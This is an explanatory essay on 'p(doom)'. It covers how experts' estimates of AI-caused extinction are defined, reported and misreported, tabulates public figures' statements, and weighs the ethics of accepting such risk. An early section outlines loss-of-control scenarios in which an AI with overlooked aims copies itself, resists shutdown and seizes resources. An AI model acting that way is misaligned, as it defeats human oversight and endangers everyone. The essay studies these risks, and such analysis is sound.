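# Is any chance of human extinction from AI acceptable? The arguments, and how public figures have stated the odds

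## What a stated chance of extinction means

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it may kill every human, and a number of them have estimated the chance, often at 10% or more. Such an estimate is called p(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. People define "doom" differently, which is one reason that two people who both say "10%" may disagree about nearly everything, and two people whose figures differ by a factor of four may hold the same beliefs.

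The expression "p(doom)" seems to come from a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler thought people consistently overestimated p(doom), wanted to know why, and suspected that some of them liked the attention. For years the term remained shorthand among forum regulars and AI researchers. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn about AI in public.

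### How AI could kill everyone

Experts mostly worry about two routes to extinction, which Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, summed up as people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it. In the first, the AI obeys users who want to kill. The usual example is a disease. AI systems can already describe dangerous pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios in which states, institutions or individuals intend to kill. In one, rival countries guard their borders with drone fleets that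 follow fixed rules for striking back, and each automatic reply sets off a larger one until almost everybody is dead. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen for which only its own staff have a vaccine.

On the other route, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of getting control back. In outline, developers build a system that plans better than they do and whose aims differ from theirs in some way they have missed. It copies itself to other machines and resists attempts to shut it down, then attacks people or takes what they need to live. Many accounts involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and in some, AI helps build its successors faster than people can understand them. The system need not hate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026)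 explains that more resources and continued operation could be useful to a system whatever its task. Critch and Tsimerman also describe a version with no intent to kill, in which machines come to run the economy, solar panels cover the farmland because that pays better, and most people starve. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, which used evidence published before December 2025, the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

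### A probability with no frequency behind it

An insurer can work out the chance that a house burns down this year by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do the same for extinction by AI. As the software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, put it, no one has observed such an event and no established field has a record of predicting one. (If it had happened, there would be no one left to keep the record.)

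A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that something will happen, used where there is no record of past frequencies. On one interpretation, a person who sincerely answers 10% is as confident of doom as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten without looking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at the number, and that each person weighs such things as how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to give it the right aims, and how well governments will cope. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has offered a figure of his own, called all such figures wild guesses and "gut feeling".

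Events will not settle who was right, either. We can check a weather forecaster by collecting all the days given a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but with human extinction there is only one trial. If humanity is still around in ten years, that will count a little against the person who said 10% and heavily against the person who said 99%, but it will prove neither wrong.

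### Why two numbers may not be comparable

To compare two people's estimates, we need to know what outcome each one covers, over what period, what conditions it assumes, and whether it allows for efforts to prevent that outcome. Most public statements leave out at least one of these.

Extinction, taken strictly, is the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed seven billion people would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction must therefore explain how something that wrecks civilisation would also kill the survivors, since people live all over the planet and do not all depend equally on modern infrastructure. The term "existential catastrophe" is broader, covering both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. That could be a collapse from which nobody can ever rebuild, or a lasting loss of control over the future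 in which people might go on living in large numbers and even in comfort. Phrases like "really bad" are broader still and have no agreed boundary.

One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%. In the breakdown that *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces, 11 of the 20 percentage points are for deaths in an AI takeover and 9 are for other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 20% also includes outcomes in which some humans survive. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner misreport the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known one in six, for all dangers together up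 to 2100, as a probability of human extinction, when it is for the broader category of existential catastrophe.

A stated chance of extinction also needs a time span. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The time span is easily left out, as in the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Without it, a reader cannot compare the figure with those for other dangers, because most safety limits use annual risk, the chance of an event in a single year.

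The conversion is simple if one supposes that the risk is the same every year. For a 10% risk over ten years, the chance of getting through one year, raised to the tenth power, has to come to 90%:

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1.05% a year, or one chance in 95, if the risk is the same every year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is less accurate for larger numbers (50% in a decade is 6.7% a year, not 5%). At 1.05% a year, the chance of extinction over a century would be 65%. Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification, since anyone who expects the danger to begin with the first superintelligence would put very little of the risk in the years before it.

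A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened, for example extinction given that someone builds superintelligence. Isaac King, who wanted people to drop the term p(doom), listed several of its meanings in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after superintelligence arrives, if it does. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely but nearly always fatal can give the same overall number as someone who thinks it is almost certain and mostly harmless, yet they would want very different things done about it. Some surveys try to deal with this by stating the condition in the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), many questions were conditional on a particular scenario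 of AI progress.

Speakers most often leave out what they expect people to do to prevent the outcome, perhaps because that is the hardest detail to pin down. Ord based his one in six on the assumption that humanity will make a serious effort, and wrote that his figure would otherwise have been substantially higher. Christiano once gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and about 50% if nobody makes any effort to avoid it, though he admitted that "no effort" is not a very clear idea. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single numbers for this reason. It distinguishes people with a high p(doom) who think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe from those who think it can but will not, and warns that listeners who mistake the second belief for the first may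 give up on preventing a disaster they could have averted. The word "doom" makes this mistake easier because, as a reader commented on *Taboo P(doom)*, "p(doom)" can sound like the probability that we are doomed already.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts asked each AI researcher it surveyed one of three questions, none of which was about extinction alone. The first was about future AI advances causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second was about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years.

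### One person, three numbers

Suppose someone believes there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040, a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it is built, and a 50% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. The chance that all three happen is the product of these probabilities, because the second and third each assume that the earlier events have happened.

| Question | Working | Answer |
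|---|---|---|
| If superintelligence is built by 2040, will it cause an existential catastrophe? | given | 20% |
| Will superintelligence be built by 2040 and cause an existential catastrophe? | 50% × 20% | 10% |
| Will superintelligence be built by 2040 and kill everyone? | 50% × 20% × 50% | 5% |

This person can truthfully give 20%, 10% or 5% as their p(doom). The 10% has two possible meanings, because it is also the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if it is built (20% × 50%). So if this person says "10%" in two interviews, they may be answering a different question each time.

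The calculations leave out superintelligence that arrives after 2040 and disasters that don't require superintelligence, such as an engineered plague. A full p(doom) would include both, which is one reason to expect it to be higher than any line of the table that starts from the chance of superintelligence by 2040. The calculations also set a date only for the arrival of superintelligence, not for the catastrophe itself.

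### "Non-zero", expected loss and risk thresholds

Many speakers avoid giving a number and say that the chance of extinction is "non-zero". Strictly, this means only that extinction is possible, which few people deny. One in a billion is non-zero, and so are one in ten and 99%. In practice, people use the word across this whole range. A sceptic may mean a chance too small to think about, while Axios used it for the announcement in which Hubinger had given his figure of more than 10%. "More than 10%" is also imprecise, though less so, because it sets a minimum but no maximum.

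A numerical probability can be used to compute an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. There are a little over eight billion people, so a 5% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of about 400 million lives. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) used the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to argue that small reductions are worth the trouble, because lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, saves over eight million lives in expectation. Expected loss allows such a gamble to be compared with certain losses, but it doesn't predict the number of deaths, since either everyone dies or, as far as this danger goes, no one does. These figures count only people alive now, and would be far larger if they included the generations that extinction would prevent.

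A risk threshold, by contrast, is a level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, however large its benefit. Applying one requires showing which side of it the activity falls on. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. People still use thresholds informally. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* calls a 5% chance of killing everyone far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI, which implies a threshold well below 5% but does not specify it.

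People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about whether anyone may take the risk. Some hold that even a small chance of killing everyone is too high, whatever benefits AI might bring. Others would accept a sizeable chance for those benefits. Some argue that stopping AI development would not by itself remove the danger. Still others give the numbers no weight because they think a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, an argument recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025).

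## What public figures have said, and in what form

### The statement of May 2023

In late May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, company heads and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single 22-word sentence, they declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The list of names begins with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who founded modern AI. Next come Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Other signatories include Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu, two co-founders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A few signatories had worked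 on the dangers to which the statement compares AI, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The Center wanted a short statement because people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. It hoped to open up discussion and show how many experts took those risks seriously. Giving odds would probably have made this harder, because the signatories would first have had to agree on which outcome they meant, by what date and under what conditions, and some of them object to such numbers altogether. The statement is about priorities, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign it. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them by how likely each is to kill everyone.

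In October, Fortune (2023) described the signatories as "calling for urgent regulation of AI", although the sentence they signed doesn't mention regulation.

### Answers without a number

Interviewers have since asked several of the signatories for their own odds, and some won't give any. In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), which Fridman explained as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that he had no number, because giving one would suggest a precision that isn't there, but that the risk is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". "Non-negligible" is more informative than "non-zero", since Hassabis probably meant it to rule out very small probabilities. He also wanted perhaps ten times as much work on defining and addressing the risks.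 In an earlier interview he had cited the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun, another eminent AI scientist, as a sign that nobody knows.

Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who also signed in 2023, gave a shorter version of this answer in August 2026. She said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, as Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...* In the article, Ibrahim also disputes Musk's forecast that money won't matter by 2036. The headline describes this as disagreeing with his predictions, which a reader could easily take to mean his odds of extinction.

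On 30 July 2026 a reporter for TMZ, a celebrity news site, asked Sam Altman on Capitol Hill what percentage chance there was that AI would wipe out humanity. He replied that the odds were "very low" but refused to give a number or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He added that anyone with an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future. "Very low" is still an estimate, but one listener might take it to mean one in a million and another 5%.

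Six weeks later, amid the uproar over an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, Altman said that no gamble with humanity is OK (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He then posted on X that AI progress could go "very badly" in two ways: people could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He again gave no odds. These statements are consistent with "very low", since someone may refuse even a small chance of killing everyone.

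Axios quoted LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, as saying that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranks the two dangers without giving odds for either. To get an upper limit from it, a reader would need LeCun's odds of nuclear war over the same period. Two people who accept the comparison could still give very different odds of doom from AI if they disagree widely about the odds of nuclear war.

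### Optimism beside a high risk

In June 2025 Fridman also asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, about p(doom). Pichai's answer is hard to interpret. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says he is optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, but "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Literally, he denied that the risk is high. But after saying he was optimistic, he would be expected to follow "but" with an admission that the risk is high, and he may have switched sentences midway.

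Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quoted Pichai's remark but replaced the words "that doesn't mean I think" with an ellipsis, which left only the alarming reading. Windows Central took its quotation from Axios and ran a headline saying that Pichai considered the probability of doom "pretty high", though he had given no probability.

If Pichai did mean that the underlying risk is high, he was optimistic about the response to it. On that reading, disaster would be likely if nobody did anything, and less likely once people saw it coming and acted. A person can consistently hold both views because the two probabilities are conditional on different responses.

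After his company released the model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said "Most likely it'll be good", and added that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Reporters have put his p(doom) at "as high as 20%" (Axios) and at between 10% and 20% (Shontell). *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) gives his 2024 estimate as a 20% chance that AI would destroy humanity. None of the three sources identifies the occasion for his estimate. A 20% chance of doom is compatible with "most likely good", since it leaves up to 80% for good outcomes, but the emphasis is different.

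### Answers with a number

The most widely quoted figures are Hinton's and Amodei's, and each man has given more than one. Hinton spoke to BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, and Macao News covered the interview in *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024). He spoke to CBS News in April 2025, and Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* took its quotations from that interview. Amodei answered a question from Fortune (2023) in July 2023 and another at an Axios conference in September 2025.

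In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year, problems with misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended) would stop "you" from going about life normally. Wennerberg (2026) reprinted the post in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The possibilities Shlegeris listed were death, enslavement and collateral damage, for example from a major war or the release of a biological weapon. The 20% covers more than extinction, since people could live through several of these outcomes, and Shlegeris did not give separate odds for each.

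In September 2026, Hubinger posted a figure of more than 10% for the death of all humans within a decade. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, so Shlegeris's number is nearly twenty times as high. But the two can't be compared directly, because readers can't tell from Shlegeris's post how much of the 20% was for the death of all humans.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version ends with AI exterminating humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of such forecasts, reported Alexander's odds of extinction by AI as between one in five and one in three (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Pinker took one in five from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* and one in three from a post about why Alexander is "not as much of a doomer" as some, so the figures are better read as two estimates than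 as a single range.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has stated his view most prominently as a conditional, in the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title amounts to a probability near 100% that everyone dies if superintelligence is built. It doesn't give an overall p(doom), which would also depend on whether governments or companies prevent that, as Yudkowsky wants them to. Researchers at his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise made their warning in *The Problem* conditional on someone building AI smarter than humans. They would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

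The table includes only statements that a reader can trace to an interview, a post or a public event, so it excludes Musk's percentages and LeCun's comparison. It also excludes the 99.99% that Axios attributed to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy without saying what outcome or period he meant.

| Who | When | Figure or wording | Outcome | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | none | Fortune |
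| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | 30 years | Macao News, Royle |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2025 | "sort of 10% to 20%" | AI takes over | none | Fortune |
| Sundar Pichai | June 2025 | "optimistic", no number | "p(doom) scenarios" | none | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Demis Hassabis | July 2025 | "non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | civilisation destroys itself | none | Lex Fridman Podcast |
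| Elon Musk | July 2025 | "Most likely it'll be good" | not specified | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Sam Altman | July 2026 | "very low", no number | AI wipes out humanity | none | TMZ |
| Lila Ibrahim | August 2026 | "not zero" | human extinction | none | Royle |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Wennerberg |
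| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | "maybe 20%" | death, enslavement or severe disruption | 1 year | Wennerberg |
| Scott Alexander | two blog posts | one in five; one in three | human extinction | none | Pinker |

Only three of the twelve rows have a time span. Seven rows have a number, and three of those numbers are for the end of humanity. Amodei's two are for things going wrong or going badly, Hinton's second is for AI taking over, and Shlegeris's is for a mixture of disasters. The table can't show how seriously a speaker meant a number, or whether the speaker or the interviewer chose the words for the outcome.

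### Hinton's 10–20%

In early 2023, an interviewer asked Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and said it was somewhere between zero and 100%, adding only that it was "not inconceivable".

By December 2024 he had raised his earlier estimate of 10%, Macao News reported, because the technology was developing "much faster" than he had expected. The article describes the predicted outcome as a "catastrophe" in the headline, the wiping out of humanity in the summary and AI "destroying humanity" in the text. Royle later gave the new estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades.

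Four months after the BBC interview, Hinton told CBS News that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". He said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk. The headline of CBS News' article, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, also referred to takeover, not extinction. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hinton as estimating a 10–20% chance that AI "causes human extinction". Reports of the BBC interview would support that wording, but his words on CBS would not.

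An AI takeover need not kill everyone. If Hinton's figures for takeover and extinction were both exact, nearly every takeover would have to end in extinction, at least in the long run, which is a much stronger claim than either figure alone. He more likely uses "10% to 20%" to express a general belief that disaster is unlikely but far from remote, rather than to give separately calculated odds for each kind of disaster.

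On CBS, Hinton called the figure a "wild guess", a term he later applied to all such estimates. He also said that pretty much all the experts could agree that the chance was above 1% and below 99%. With guesses this rough, 10% is hard to tell from 15%, so the rise from 10% in 2024 is weak evidence of how far his view had moved.

He explained the danger on CBS without using the number. He compared humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He also thought an AI takeover was more likely if companies kept putting profit first, so his odds depend partly on what people do.

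### Amodei's 25%

In July 2023, about six weeks after Amodei signed the statement, a Fortune journalist asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go "really well", with "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He had advised the audience not to "freak out" about long-term existential risks, which he thought were real but not imminent. He did not specify whether the 10% or 20% referred to those risks or to any serious failure.

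At the conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is mediocre, or good for some people and terrible for others. Either he meant the two phrases broadly enough to include such futures or he was speaking loosely. Either way, readers can't derive a probability of extinction from his answer.

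Some journalists treated Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" as an estimate of the chance of human extinction. In its report on the conference, Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that things go south with AI, and "specifically that it destroys humanity". Windows Central wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all". Royle, quoting Amodei in 2026, inserted "(i.e., our existence)" to define the future that might go really, really badly. A year after the conference, Axios quoted Amodei's phrase correctly, but as evidence that influential people had been echoing Hubinger's view of extinction for years. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the phrase more cautiously, as covering several large-scale harms, including existential risks, badly misused AI and threats to the systems that societies run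 on.

VandeHei had asked about p(doom), which many people equate with extinction, and Amodei answered without correcting him, which supports the narrower reading. But Amodei had just objected to the term, and he answered in vaguer words. In 2026, Altman listed two ways AI could go "very badly", and one was a concentration of power that most people might well survive. Amodei could have been thinking of something similar.

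It is also unclear whether he had become more pessimistic. The number rose from "10% or 20%" to 25%, but the outcome also changed from going "wrong" to going "really, really badly", which sounds worse. If he meant both phrases exactly, he now thought the more severe outcome was more likely than the milder one had seemed to him two years before. If he was speaking loosely both times, the change may mean nothing. Crouse, Shontell and Axios have all given his estimate as 10–25%, which covers both answers but doesn't show the difference in what he was asked.

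### How the numbers change in reporting

The change often happens in the definition. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Many people in the field use the term more broadly, as the previous section explained. A writer who adopts the narrow definition turns every number called a p(doom) into an estimate of extinction, even if the writer copies each one correctly.

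Time spans can get shorter when estimates are repeated. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post, which used the phrase "within the next decade", but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over that decade comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the earlier date more than doubles the implied risk for that period.

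Pinker noted that Alexander had given no dates for his odds of extinction, and then mentioned that *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the most likely year. A hurried reader could conclude that Alexander expects extinction within weeks. But in the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the killing takes place in mid-2030.

Wennerberg reproduced Shlegeris's wording in full, including its mention of enslavement and collateral damage, but then imagined how someone would feel if they believed in "a 10-50% chance of human extinction next year". Neither Shlegeris nor Hubinger had given that estimate. Shlegeris's 20% included outcomes other than extinction, and Hubinger's figure covered ten years rather than one.

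Windows Central wrote in 2025 that "multiple reports" suggest a 99.999999% probability that AI could end humanity, but it didn't name anyone who had made that estimate. Axios gave Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. The four extra nines in the Windows Central figure cut the chance of survival from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

Most of these changes make the danger bigger, nearer or more certain, but these are only a few examples, and a proper count might find just as many in the other direction. The writers were not all trying to frighten people. Shendruk wanted readers to stop trusting such numbers, and Pinker thinks the fear of AI doom is mistaken. Overstating an estimate makes it easier for sceptics like them to dismiss.

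### Estimates from people who run AI companies

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each lead a frontier lab. Pichai runs the company that owns Google DeepMind, and Musk founded xAI. Ibrahim and Hubinger work for labs. Hinton left Google in 2023.

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, marks the name of anyone who builds or funds AI systems. A note calls this "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty". The chart also groups people by whether they think external control of AI can work, since two people may reach the same estimate for different reasons.

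A conflict of interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but we can't use it to decide whether an estimate is too high or too low. A company head who gives high odds may be advertising how powerful the product is, a suspicion that Crouse mentions. One who gives low odds may be reassuring investors or lawmakers. Altman said "very low" on a visit to Washington, where he was meeting lawmakers and officials to discuss AI policy and OpenAI's upcoming models, so he had a motive to reassure them. Someone who says 25% may also have a motive, if they want to sell AI. Either answer could still be sincere and correct.

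The heads of AI labs give different answers, so running a lab doesn't seem to dictate what a person says about the odds. Altman said "very low", Hassabis "non-negligible" and Amodei 25%, although they were describing different outcomes, which may explain part of the spread. People who run no frontier lab differ even more, from LeCun at the low end to Yampolskiy at the high end. The heads of labs do know things that most people don't, because they see models before release and test results that their companies may never publish.

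## The view that even a small chance is too high

If Altman meant literally that no gamble with humanity is OK, he ruled out his own "very low" odds as well as Amodei's 25%. Few people who defend this view go that far, since almost everything anyone does carries some chance of disaster. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) notes that even crossing a street could set off events that end in a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰, or one in a million million million million million, and would not object to an AI model that carried a risk of 10⁻³⁰. Defenders of this view hold that the acceptable chance is far below the 1%, 10% or 25% that people in the field talk about, and that the hoped-for benefits do not justify risks that large.

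Defenders of this view give three independent reasons: the loss would be enormous, nobody could recover from it or learn from it, and the people in danger never agreed to the risk.

### The size of the loss

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nearly anyone would refuse, even though only four lives are at stake. A 1% chance of losing all 8.2 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 82 million lives, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

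That sum counts only deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who estimates the size of such a loss has to choose which consequences to count and how to value them.

A large population multiplies the benefits of AI as well as the danger, so the 82 million alone doesn't show that a 1% risk is too high. For a person with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death now reduces life expectancy by about five months, regardless of how many other people there are. The taxi driver's offer is absurd mainly because five minutes is such a small benefit. If AI gave the average person more than five extra months of life, people alive today would live longer on average, even after accounting for the risk. Models in which the benefits outweigh the risk start from this reasoning.

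Häggström grants that a new AI model might do far more good than that. But he thinks Altman has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because the stakes are also vastly greater, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Greater stakes add little to his case, though, if the possible benefits grow as much as the possible harms. Extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of only if something is lost besides the lives of the people now at risk.

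### Why losing everyone may be worse than losing 99%

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people see it the other way round. Most people are right if we count only deaths. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing the survivors too would add 82 million. Parfit's reason was that survivors can have descendants. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the few thousand years of civilisation so far are a tiny fraction of its possible history.

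Parfit gave two arguments for this conclusion. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Other people see little value in a mere sum, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. So one can agree with Parfit without believing that a world gets better the more happy people it contains.

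Counting future people adds much more to the harm of extinction than to the benefits of AI. If developers built superintelligence fifty years later and more safely, the generations after that would lose very little from the delay, but they would lose everything from extinction. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 trillion lives.

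Many people don't accept that these lives belong in the sum. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, and someone who never exists can't be deprived of anything. Parfit's last step then shrinks to roughly the 82 million extra deaths, though it may stay somewhat larger because people alive now can care about what comes after them. Häggström says in *Full speed ahead!* that he does, and criticises a recent analysis by Bostrom for leaving out such preferences. In the earlier paper, though, he calls future generations an "impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone we love by 2030.

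The case for spending money to prevent catastrophes is strong even if we ignore future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the kind of cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest of the US Department of Transportation's figures, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits to them alone would exceed the cost. The 0.1-point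 reduction is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley admit would need more space to defend fully, though they think 0.5 points is nearer the truth.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that took the latter literally would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, which most voters would not accept. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation.

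But cost-benefit analysis also counts what people give up by being careful, and Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation might deprive the present generation of cures for diseases. A government could pass their test by paying for safety research while companies kept building AI. So if only people alive today count, the size of the loss justifies spending a great deal to reduce the risk, but it justifies stopping AI development only if the benefits are too small to make up for the danger.

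### No recovery, and many chances to lose

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and studying the failures, but nobody would be left to study a failure that caused human extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives car air bags as an example of the usual method. Before air bags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies representing people of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women. Air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers used data from real accidents to make them safer.

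Häggström finds one precedent for this kind of gamble. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, and three of them studied the question more closely. In a written report dated 1946, a year after the test, they concluded that ignition was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help, and that further research was needed. OpenAI released it anyway. Neither gamble ended in disaster, but that is weak evidence that either was wise, because people can look back on such a gamble only if they survived it.

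Because extinction can happen only once, the expected-loss figure of 82 million is also a less natural guide than it looks. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that expected values are a good guide when chance evens out over many cases. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. Chance can't even out in a single event, and Hansson names nuclear war as a disaster too large for any number of other decisions to offset.

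This can support either side. Someone who wants to take the gamble can say that the 82 million is only a product of two numbers, while someone who wants to refuse it can be more cautious than expected values allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who goes by expected deaths cannot consistently prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, because the first comes to 0.001 expected deaths and the second to 0.0005. Yet it seems reasonable to want above all to avoid the larger disaster. A person who feels this way about extinction can reject AI even if the average outcome looks good.

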